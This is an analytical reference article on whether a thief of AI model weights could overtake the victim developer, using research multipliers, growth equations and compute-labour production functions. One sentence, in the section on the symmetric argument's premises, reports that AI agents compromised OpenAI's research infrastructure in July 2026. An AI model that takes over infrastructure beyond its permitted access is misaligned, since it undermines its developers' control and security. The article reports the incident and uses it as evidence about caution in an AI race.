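# Can a Thief of AI Models Overtake Their Developer? The Symmetric Acceleration Argument

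## What is stolen, and why people disagree about what follows

Leading AI companies now use their own best models to help build the next ones. Some writers on AI security fear that a rival company or state that stole such a model (the *thief*) could do the same and catch up with the developer (the *victim*), or even overtake it. Sceptics reply with the symmetric acceleration argument, which is that the victim still has the model, as well as its own computers, staff and know-how, so the model should speed up the victim's research at least as much as the thief's, and the victim should stay ahead.

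### Weights and secrets

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers are the model weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a model in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model without paying for the data, staff or computing time used to develop it. The developer keeps its own copy, so after a theft both it and the thief can run the same model.

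The weights file contains little about how to make a better model. That knowledge consists of unpublished methods for building and training models, which Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, and it is kept in code, documents and people's heads. Banerjee judges in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture (the layout of the network) and not much else. Because weights reveal so little, Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, would do little for China without the algorithmic secrets. China would have had one good model, which would have become outdated.

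A model that can do AI research is different, because the thief can use it to work on the missing recipe. The dispute is about such models, mainly ones that the developer uses internally and has not yet released. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up research, and less if it doesn't.

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights seems to be public. The incidents people cite involve code or employee accounts instead. Aschenbrenner points to the arrest of a Chinese national over the theft of AI code from Google. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, opens with a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, when a cybersecurity startup called Hacktron took control of two employee accounts. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is not a theft of weights either. The lack of public cases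 is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. Banerjee notes that a state would face diplomatic consequences if the world learned that it had stolen an American frontier model, so a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet.

### What a research multiplier measures

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation, so automation is a matter of degree. The report, which grew out of a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, divides the work roughly between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep the runs from crashing, fix bugs and put together datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret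 odd results and decide which ideas get computing time. AI has so far helped most with the engineering.

Much of this work's output is algorithmic progress, which means more capability from the same compute (computing power). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach a given capability.

The research multiplier is how many times faster such progress goes when AI does part of the work than when people work alone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a background paper to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a usable definition. It compares two versions of the leading developer, neither of which may scale up its compute much. One uses AI in its research as normal, and the other may not use any AI system from after 2024. If the second needs five weeks to get as far as the first gets in one, the multiplier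 is 5. If Epoch's figure is roughly the unaided pace, a developer with that multiplier would make a year's sixfold saving in about ten weeks.

The definition covers only algorithmic progress. Developers also improve their models by training them on more hardware, and faster research doesn't by itself speed that up. Better algorithms can go into the next model almost at once, whereas new chip designs take a long time to reach mass production. So a multiplier of 5 means less than five times faster progress overall.

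The research multiplier is also much smaller than the speed-up of any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding work of a company's best engineer 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They guess that it would speed up the coding part of research about 100 times. But they give it a research multiplier of only 5, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to try next. They give the next milestone, a system that also replaces the best human researchers, a multiplier of 25. They acknowledge that these estimates rest heavily on intuitive judgement.

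Another limitation of the multiplier, which matters more for thefts than for forecasts, is that it compares a developer only with itself. A weak laboratory with a multiplier of 5 can easily be slower than a strong one with a multiplier of 3. Comparing victim and thief requires a common unit. A convenient one is the *ordinary month*, the progress that the victim's researchers would make in a month without AI. A victim with a multiplier of 5 covers five ordinary months per calendar month. A thief with the same model and multiplier, but whose unaided researchers work at half the victim's pace, covers only two and a half. The *progress lead* is the distance between the two sides in ordinary months.

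### How far research automation had come by late 2026

The leading developers all but agree that their multiplier is above 1. How far above is much less clear.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to several days. In mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation contributed 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. People still choose the priorities, though, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, among those that would take a human four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a full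 automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports similar findings. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true number was somewhat lower. Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it lagged well behind them in judging which goals to pursue.

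None of these numbers is a research multiplier, and the conversion shrinks them a good deal. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, contains a worked example. Suppose that AI help were really as good as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Experiments would still compete for the same compute, so algorithmic progress would go up by less than four, by something like

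4^0.55 ≈ 2.15.

That is the research multiplier. The exponent 0.55 is a guess at how much labour counts relative to compute, and Redwood treats anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would put the multiplier between about 1.5 and 2.6. If two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, overall progress then goes up by

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

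Redwood also doubted the premise of a fourfold speed-up in labour. Its own low-confidence guess was about 1.55, which gives a multiplier of roughly 1.3 by the same formula.

Things have probably changed since then. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects in *An Alien Mind* that the current speed of progress could continue until AI systems largely drive their own development. Neither gives a multiplier. Outside experts disagree more. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe could not agree whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off, and they warned that new data might not settle the matter, since each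 camp interprets the data according to its own view of how research works.

So a thief in late 2026 would get a model that speeds up research but still needs people to direct it. The strong form of the worry is about a somewhat more capable model.

### The worry

Aschenbrenner worries that China or another adversary could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI that improves AI sets off a very rapid rise in capability. He calls this perhaps the scenario that most keeps him up at night. He argues that China could then immediately automate its own AI research and launch its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind, and the US would lose any lead it had.

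The reasoning is that a lead in AI consists largely of accumulated work, and a laggard that steals the model file gets the result of that work all at once. It no longer has to develop its own automated researcher, and it can produce research labour, which used to be scarce, by running more copies of the stolen one.

Banerjee gives a numerical example of the same idea in a post marked as "hastily written". The post supposes that OpenAI is using a future model, "GPT-8", internally, with a research multiplier of 5. A thief could also deploy the model internally and speed up its own research fivefold, which Banerjee thinks would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog.

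In this example, OpenAI has the fivefold speed-up from the start. Assume for simplicity that the two sides' unaided researchers are equally fast. Before the theft, OpenAI makes five ordinary months of progress per calendar month and the laggard makes one, so the lead grows by four ordinary months every month. After the theft, both make five, and the lead stops growing. That is an enormous improvement for the laggard, and "dramatically easier" is a fair description of it. But the theft only removes a handicap. To leapfrog OpenAI, the laggard would have to be faster for at least some time, and nothing in the example makes it faster.

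### The reply

This gap in the worry is where the symmetric argument comes in. It seems to have no canonical statement. The nearest thing is a view that Aschenbrenner attributes to unnamed others in order to reject it: that even if American secrets or weights leak, American developers will still end up just ahead "by being faster in other ways". That leaves open what the other ways are. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

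1. After the theft, victim and thief hold the same model.
2. The victim has at least as much compute, staff and know-how as the thief, and this stays true.
3. The speed of each side's research depends only on its model and on these resources, and having more of them never makes it slower.
4. Therefore the victim's research goes at least as fast as the thief's, and whoever was ahead on the day of the theft stays ahead.

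Premise 1 describes only the first day. After that, each side trains new models. The victim is at least as fast and starts from at least as good a position, so it should reach each better model first. Its multiplier then rises first too, so the conclusion carries forward from one generation to the next.

The argument is valid, or close to it, so anyone who thinks the thief could win has to deny a premise. Aschenbrenner denies two. Against premise 2, he thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States, because a 100-gigawatt cluster would be much easier to build there. If the theft makes the two sides equal in models, the side with more computers could pull ahead. Pachocki gives this objection some indirect support when he observes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. If he is right, a victim with better people but fewer chips is in a weaker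 position than its know-how alone would suggest.

Aschenbrenner argues against premise 3 that China might not have the "reasonable and unreasonable caution" that will slow the United States down. Speed would then depend on how much of its capacity each side is willing to use, which the premise leaves out. OpenAI recently accepted a small delay out of caution that a thief in a hurry might not have accepted. In July 2026 it found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it reports that it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

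Premise 2 also has a weaker point than the one Aschenbrenner challenges. Compute is a quantity, so we can say that one side has at least as much as the other. Know-how is harder to compare, because a thief can know less than the victim overall and still know a few useful things that the victim doesn't.

### Helping, catching up and overtaking

People on both sides of this dispute tend to conflate three claims: that theft speeds up the thief's research, that it erases the developer's lead, and that it puts the thief ahead. *Catching up* means that the lead shrinks, and *overtaking* means that it becomes negative.

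These claims are far apart, because a theft can help the thief and even erase the victim's lead without putting the thief ahead. Suppose the victim is 12 ordinary months ahead, the thief's unaided researchers work half as fast as the victim's, and the model multiplies each side's speed by 5. The theft then raises the thief's speed from half an ordinary month per calendar month to two and a half. Suppose also, generously to the thief, that the theft immediately erases the whole 12-month lead. The victim still covers five ordinary months per calendar month, so it pulls ahead again at once and leads by 10 ordinary months after four calendar months.

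The symmetric argument is only against the claim that a thief can overtake the developer. It is consistent with theft helping the thief, and even with the developer's lead falling to zero on the day of the theft.

The comparison in ordinary months also misses one kind of loss. In the example, the victim leads by 10 ordinary months. With the stolen model, the thief gains two and a half ordinary months per calendar month, so it needs four calendar months to reach the victim's current level. Without the model, it would gain only half an ordinary month per calendar month and need twenty calendar months. This waiting time is the *calendar lag*, and the theft has cut it to a fifth although the lead in ordinary months is the same. For many purposes the lag is what matters. Aschenbrenner's second answer to the sceptics is about this. Even if the United States stays in front, he argues, a lead of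 one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for getting safety right, and a lead of one or two months leaves none.

Under this classification, the writers who sound most alarmed disagree with the symmetric argument less than they first appear to. Banerjee's word "leapfrog" implies that the thief would overtake the developer, but the reasoning behind it supports only the claim that theft helps. Aschenbrenner mainly claims that the lead would vanish, and the further claim that China might win depends on the extra assumptions about construction and caution. Harjas, writing in December 2026, argues that a stolen superhuman automated researcher would "erase America's advantage at the worst possible moment", but does not suggest that the thief would pull ahead.

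Harjas fears losing a lead that the laboratories could "burn" on safety by slowing down while they are still in front. The symmetric argument is less reassuring here than it seems, because the victim in the invented case rebuilds its lead only by continuing at full speed. If it dropped to half speed to be careful, it would make two and a half ordinary months of progress per month, the same as the thief, and no new lead would open. The leading developers are seriously discussing such slowdowns. Amodei argues for deliberately slowing the improvement of capabilities, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

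## Writing down the condition for overtaking

A short equation shows what determines how long a victim could slow down or stop before a thief passed it. Let S be a side's level of software, meaning how good its methods and models are, regardless of how much hardware it has to run them on. S is measured in ordinary months of progress. Let f(S) be the side's speed at that level, in ordinary months of progress per calendar month. The victim's f is its research multiplier, and the thief's f is its own research multiplier times the speed of its unaided researchers relative to the victim's.

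The growth law is

dS/dt = f(S).

A side's level determines its speed, and its speed determines how soon it reaches the next level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this equation to study AI that improves AI, and derives from it the time a side needs to get from one level to another. A small step dS takes dS/f(S) months, so the whole journey from level a to level b takes

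travel time = ∫ dS/f(S), added up from a to b.

At constant speed this is just distance divided by speed. Thirty ordinary months at a speed of 10 take three calendar months.

### Two sides with the same speed at every level

Suppose the victim and the thief have the same f, and the thief is now at a software level that the victim passed L calendar months ago. The time needed to get from one level to another depends only on f, so the thief takes as long as the victim did and reaches each later level L months after the victim. On a graph of software level against time, the thief's path is the victim's path shifted L months to the right.

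The calendar lag stays at L whatever the shape of f, as long as f stays positive, so speed can rise with the level, fall, or do one and then the other. This result is useful because the shape of f is in dispute, as it was at the workshop of Toner and colleagues.

The result assumes that speed depends only on the level, not on the date. In practice, both sides keep buying computers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which speed is the product of how productive research is with a model of a given level and a research capacity that grows over time. In Gan's illustrative numbers, this capacity doubles every year. If both sides have the same capacity on the same date, the thief crosses each stretch later than the victim did, and therefore with more computers and in less time. The calendar lag then roughly halves each year but never reaches zero, so the thief still never catches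 up.

Ord points out another simplification. Real progress comes in steps, because someone has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next one. If the calendar lag is shorter than one step, victim and thief spend part of the time on the same step. The thief would then draw level, fall behind and draw level again, but never get ahead.

### Why a faster victim stays ahead

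A thief will rarely be the victim's exact equal, but the core of the symmetric acceleration argument is sound as long as the victim is at least as fast as the thief at every level. To reach any level above the victim's present one, the thief must first get to where the victim is now, which takes some time. It must then make the same progress as the victim, at no greater speed. The thief therefore reaches every such level later than the victim and never overtakes it.

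The condition compares the thief's and the victim's speeds at the same level, because comparing them on the same date can mislead. If research gets harder as it advances, the victim may well be moving more slowly today than the thief only because it is further ahead. The shrinking lead then makes the thief look likely to win, even though it will slow down at least as much when it reaches the harder problems.

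Gan reaches the same conclusion from a weaker condition, proving that a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. The follower in Gan's model also advances through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it adds a lot when the follower is far behind, less as the gap shrinks, and nothing once the two are level. With Gan's numbers, it supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower can therefore gain on the leader for a long time even when Gan's condition holds.

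So the speeds that matter are those at the moment of a tie. At a tie the thief and the developer have equally good models, and the help these models give to research appears on both sides of Gan's condition and cancels, leaving only each party's research capacity. This is a strong result for the sceptic, because the size of the stolen multiplier has no bearing on whether the thief can pass. The result assumes that both parties get the same help from the same model.

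### The test for arriving first

Either side can lose time. The victim may stop its research for a while, and the thief needs time to get the model running. Write Dᵥ and Dₜ for the victim's and the thief's delays, Sᵥ and Sₜ for their starting levels, and fᵥ and fₜ for their speeds. The thief reaches a target X first only if

Dₜ + ∫ dS/fₜ (from Sₜ to X) < Dᵥ + ∫ dS/fᵥ (from Sᵥ to X).

The same test is easier to use after splitting the thief's journey at the point where the victim starts:

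(thief's time from Sₜ to Sᵥ) + (thief's time from Sᵥ to X − victim's time from Sᵥ to X) < Dᵥ − Dₜ.

If the victim starts ahead and is at least as fast as the thief everywhere, the left side is positive, and the thief can win only if the victim loses more time than the thief. If the thief is faster over part of the distance, the left side can be negative, and the thief can win even if the victim makes no mistakes.

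Anyone who thinks the thief will win therefore has to believe at least one of three things: the thief is faster at some level, the victim suffers the longer delay, or the theft puts the thief ahead at once, for example because the thief adds the victim's methods to good ones of its own. Believing that the two will have the same model is not enough.

### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is this reference's own. The victim makes 10 ordinary months of progress per calendar month. The thief runs the same model with half the compute. Suppose speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so the thief makes 10 × √½ ≈ 7.07 ordinary months of progress per calendar month. When the thief gets the model running, the victim leads by 3 ordinary months, which represent the methods the thief lacks and the victim's progress since the thief copied the model.

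The lead then grows by 2.93 ordinary months per month and reaches about 38 ordinary months after a year. The no-crossing result applies, so the thief does not catch up.

As in Banerjee's example, the theft changes only the thief's speed. If the thief had no AI help before, it was making 0.707 ordinary months of progress per month, and the victim's lead was growing by 9.29 ordinary months per month. After the theft, the lead still grows, but at less than a third of that rate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case with smaller speedups. Its fictional American developer already works 50% faster thanks to its own model, and a theft of the weights would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%.

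An equal multiplier can also hurt the victim. Suppose the thief had twice the victim's compute instead of half. Without AI on either side, the thief would make 1.41 ordinary months of progress per month against the victim's 1, and would close a lead of 3 ordinary months in 7.2 months. If both sides went ten times faster, it would close the same lead in 22 days. Multiplying both speeds by the same number never changes whether the thief overtakes, but it divides the time needed by that number. Without the theft, the victim would make 10 ordinary months of progress per month against the thief's 1.41 and would stay ahead. In this case the thief overtakes only because of the theft, even though the model speeds up both sides equally.

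The calendar lag behaves similarly. In the original example, it is 3/7.07 = 0.42 months, or about 13 days, compared with more than four months without AI help. If a better model made both sides another five times faster and the lead stayed at 3, the lag would fall below three days.

This is consistent with Ord's expectation that faster self-improvement will widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Ord holds the calendar lag fixed, and a rival that stays three months behind falls further back in capability as everyone speeds up. A theft fixes the progress lead instead, because the thief gets software of a certain level on a certain day. From then on, faster progress on both sides shortens the time between them.

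### Stops, temporary overtaking and finish lines

The calendar lag is also the longest time the victim can stop completely without losing its lead. If it stops for more than about 13 days, the thief passes it. After a one-month stop, the thief has made 7.07 ordinary months of progress and leads by 4.07.

The victim is still the faster side when it starts again. It gains 2.93 ordinary months per month and retakes the lead after about 1.4 months. By then the thief has led for about two months in total.

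The victim loses much less of its lead by slowing down than by stopping. Under the square-root assumption, it needs only half of its research compute to match the thief's speed, so it could move the other half to safety research indefinitely and keep its lead of 3. Gan's leader could slow down even further. It normally puts half of its compute into capability research, but it would stay ahead with 0.86% of its compute, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any real country, and the result depends heavily on how weak the follower is.

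Does it matter if the thief is ahead for two months? That depends on whether there is a *finish line* within reach, a level of software at which the first to arrive settles the contest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Suppose that there is such a level. After the one-month stop, the thief gets there first if it lies less than 13.9 ordinary months beyond the point where the victim stopped. If it lies further away, the victim has time to come back. More generally, the victim can afford a longer stop when the finish line is more distant:

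| Distance from the victim's starting level to the finish line (ordinary months) | Longest stop after which the victim still arrives first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 days |
| 10 | 26 days |
| 30 | 51 days |
| 100 | 139 days |

Gan describes a case of temporary overtaking. The leader pauses for 36 months once it has a model that automates machine learning engineering. A follower six months behind secretly carries on and passes it after 12 months. Yet the leader still finishes the race first, building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field by month 39.6, less than four months after restarting. Compute kept growing during the pause, so the leader restarts with eight times the research capacity, while the follower has had to rely on its own weak research since it lost the benefit of diffusion.

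That comeback is possible only if the follower is weak. In the same equations, a follower with half the leader's compute would finish in month 24 even without diffusion, a year before the leader restarts. The thief in the running example is much more like this follower than like Gan's.

Gan also stresses that the growth equations alone can't determine what a temporary lead is worth. The paper's discussion of agreements treats being overtaken as a loss in itself, because a country might use its advantage before either side reaches the end. If only reaching the end mattered, the secret advance in Gan's scenario would achieve nothing. People may therefore agree on how fast each side advances but still disagree about whether a pause is safe, because they disagree about what counts as the end of the race.

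### When speed changes with the level

So far both sides have had constant speeds. In reality, better AI would speed up research while running out of easy ideas would slow it down, and researchers disagree about which effect is larger.

Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a quantity r, the returns to research effort. They consider a future in which AI does all the work of AI research, so that better software means a larger or more capable AI workforce. If r is above 1, the growth of this workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress fades. They cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and for two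 of the three subfields the plausible range extends well below 1. They also come from a period in which compute was growing quickly, so they may count gains from more hardware as gains from software research.

The feedback is probably weaker than that at present. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more staff or computers if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the increase per point at 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising lately. They also expect that acceleration could come in temporary spurts, because AI may speed up some parts of the work and leave others as bottlenecks.

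Whichever of these pictures is right, two sides on the same speed curve stay in the same order, and only the size of the lead changes. The progress lead equals the calendar lag times the victim's average speed over that lag. If speed rises from 10 to 100 times the ordinary rate, a constant lag of 13 days goes from being worth about 4 months of ordinary progress to about 42. If speed falls, the lead shrinks. Whether the lead is growing also depends somewhat on the scale used to measure progress, since Ord notes that the same progress in AI can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. The order of arrival and the calendar lag are the same on every scale.

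### The running example with rising speed

Now suppose each side's speed rises with its own level. At any given level, the thief's speed is 71% of the victim's. At the victim's starting level, for example, the victim's speed is 10 and the thief's would be 7.07. The victim again stops for a month. During that month the thief climbs and gets faster, while the speed at which the victim will resume stays the same. It seems possible that the victim never gets back in front.

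The outcome depends on how steeply speed rises. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by about 31%, and a doubling takes 4.5 months at today's pace. If we treat today's pace as the ordinary one, speed doubles about every 11.5 ordinary months.

| How speed changes with a side's level | Stop after which the thief passes | Thief's lead after a one-month stop (ordinary months) | Time the victim needs to retake the lead | Stop after which it never does |
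|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13 days | 4.07 | 1.39 months | none |
| Victim's speed rises by 0.5 per ordinary month gained | 14 days | 4.21 | 1.30 months | none |
| Doubles every 11.5 ordinary months | 14 days | 4.29 | 1.29 months | 35 days |
| Doubles every 5 ordinary months | 16 days | 4.51 | never | 25 days |

In most of these cases the victim retakes the lead, and doing so takes about as long as it did at constant speed. The thief needs 1.41 months to cover any stretch that the victim covers in one, so the victim wins back 0.41 months of delay for every month it travels, however speed changes along the way. At constant speeds, if the victim stops for one month, the thief spends 0.42 months closing the original gap and the other 0.58 building a head start. The victim needs 0.58 / 0.41 = 1.4 months to win that back. With rising speeds, the head start is slightly smaller, because the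 thief starts from a lower and therefore slower level and takes slightly longer to close the gap.

The victim needs enough travelling time to make up the delay, and in the last row of the table it doesn't have enough. If speed doubles every 5 ordinary months, a side starting at a speed of 10 would reach an infinite level in 0.72 months, but the victim would need 1.14 months to catch up. The thief therefore reaches an infinite level first, about five days before the victim. This can happen only if the travel time to infinity is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Speed that rises in a straight line does not satisfy this condition, so the victim eventually catches up after any stop.

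No real process reaches infinity, and Ord argues that growth of this kind would probably end well before the curve became vertical. Each round of improvement takes some minimum time, for example to train a new system, and progress can't keep accelerating in the same way once rounds are that short. Suppose each side's speed doubles every 5 ordinary months until it reaches a cap, which is 100 for the victim and 71 for the thief. The victim then retakes the lead after 1.14 months. But the thief's lead first grows from 4.5 to about 14.9 ordinary months, and when the victim draws level, both sides are 66 ordinary months beyond the point where the victim stopped, with many possible finish lines in between.

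So when progress feeds on itself, a victim that is faster at every level can still recover from a stop if the contest lasts long enough. With increasing returns, though, more progress happens during the weeks in which the thief is ahead.

### What happens at a ceiling

Software can't improve for ever on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will meet computational and physical limits. With a high multiplier, research still reaches these limits, but sooner. In an example from *AI 2027*, if human researchers would have run out of improvements after 5 to 10 years, AI that makes research 100 times faster runs out after 18 to 37 days.

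Nobody knows how far away the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI has taken over AI research. At the sixfold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimates for recent years, that would be roughly 90 to 250 ordinary months of progress. If the race in the running example began at that point and speeds stayed constant, the victim would reach the ceiling after 9 to 25 months, and the thief would reach it 4 to 11 months after the victim. These times are probably too short, because improvements should get harder to find near the limit.

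As the victim approaches the ceiling, it slows down and the thief closes in. The thief still doesn't pass, because neither can go beyond the ceiling. But the victim's progress lead shrinks to zero, so it loses everything it gained from being faster.

From then on the two sides have equally good software, so the side with more compute can train larger models and run more copies of them. In the running example that is the victim, which has twice the thief's compute. If the thief had more compute, or built data centres faster during the software race, it would end up with the more powerful AI without ever having led in software. Aschenbrenner's worry that China could outbuild the United States would then matter more than the theft, and the victim would benefit from arriving first only until the thief caught up in software.

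## Comparing the compute and labour each side puts into research

Each copy of a stolen model needs chips to run, and so does each experiment that tests its ideas. Two sides with identical weights can therefore do research at very different speeds, depending on how much compute each can give to it.

### What it costs to run a stolen model

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that high running costs make model weights less worth stealing. Developers can often get better answers by running a trained model for longer on each task. This takes more inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model rather than train it. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

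Ord considers a future in which training compute stays at roughly the level of GPT-4 while the inference compute used for each task grows a hundredfold. The theft would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which was falling about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improved. A thief that used the model as heavily as leading companies use theirs would spend far more on running it than the theft had saved.

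Fewer copies would also fit on the same hardware. Amodei estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each task takes 100 times more inference, those chips can complete only 1% as many tasks. A victim with room for a million copies would then have the equivalent of 10,000, and a thief with room for 100,000 would have the equivalent of 1,000. The theft would be worth much less to the thief, but the victim would still have ten times as many copies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same argument about efficiency gains, which leave a tenfold compute gap unchanged if both sides benefit equally.

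Ord's argument is weaker if developers use the extra inference during training. They can let a model think at length and then train a new model to give the same answers straight away. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Searching through possible moves made the program play better than its network could alone, and the next network learned to predict the results of that search. A thief who steals weights trained like this benefits from all that inference without having to run it. Ord expects developers to use extra inference both during training and when the model is in use, so stolen weights are probably worth more than the hundredfold example suggests.

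The thief also has to train successors to the stolen model, but this may take less compute than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models may still have used more. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. States and some companies could probably assemble a cluster of that size.

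So the thief's main problem is finding out what to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because developers need compute to find better algorithms.

### How labour and compute combine

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of labour and compute into an amount of research effort. Redwood Research's guess about the weight of labour gives a simple one:

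effort = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46%, doubling compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. Labour includes work done by AI copies as well as by people.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula to reinterpret a finding by METR, an outside evaluator with unusually good access to Anthropic. According to AP (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic increased research compute in proportion, the share due to AI itself falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%.

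A thief gets the model but not the additional chips. If the model doubles the productivity of research labour, a victim that also doubles its research compute does research twice as fast, but a thief that adds no compute does it only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't easily check that growth. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

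The formula also assumes a particular answer to a disputed question, which is how well labour can stand in for compute. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a developer that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. Labour and compute are *substitutes* if σ is above 1. A developer with many researchers can then get by with few chips, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully. They are *complements* if σ is below 1, and extra researchers then soon run out of chips to test their ideas on. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, like taxis and drivers, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The general formula, with Redwood's weights, is

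effort = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

As σ approaches 1, this turns into the simpler formula above.

### What the estimates say about bottlenecks

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by measuring how strongly the ratio of compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to the ratio of their prices. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. During that time, wages rose relative to the price of compute, and the companies used much more compute per employee.

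The baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Cheaper chips then don't necessarily make experiments cheaper, because the experiments grow along with the models. In this version the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it points to labour and compute being perfect complements.

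The two results are nearly opposite, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. The baseline uses better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly.

Another reason to discount the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. With that number held constant, the estimate can't be very informative about how companies substitute between staff and experiments. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments.

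The elasticity strongly affects whether AI can set off an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort only up to a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu think an explosion would then be implausible, because it would require each discovery to make the next one easier. The main reply to this bottleneck objection is that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments, since they can think harder about which ideas deserve a test and try them on small models first. Whitfill and Wu refer readers to Tom Davidson's summary of the debate. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

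Small experiments are less useful if an idea helps only in large models. Davidson (2026) discusses this problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, using a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson accepts that such designs weaken the case for an explosion, but guesses that the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

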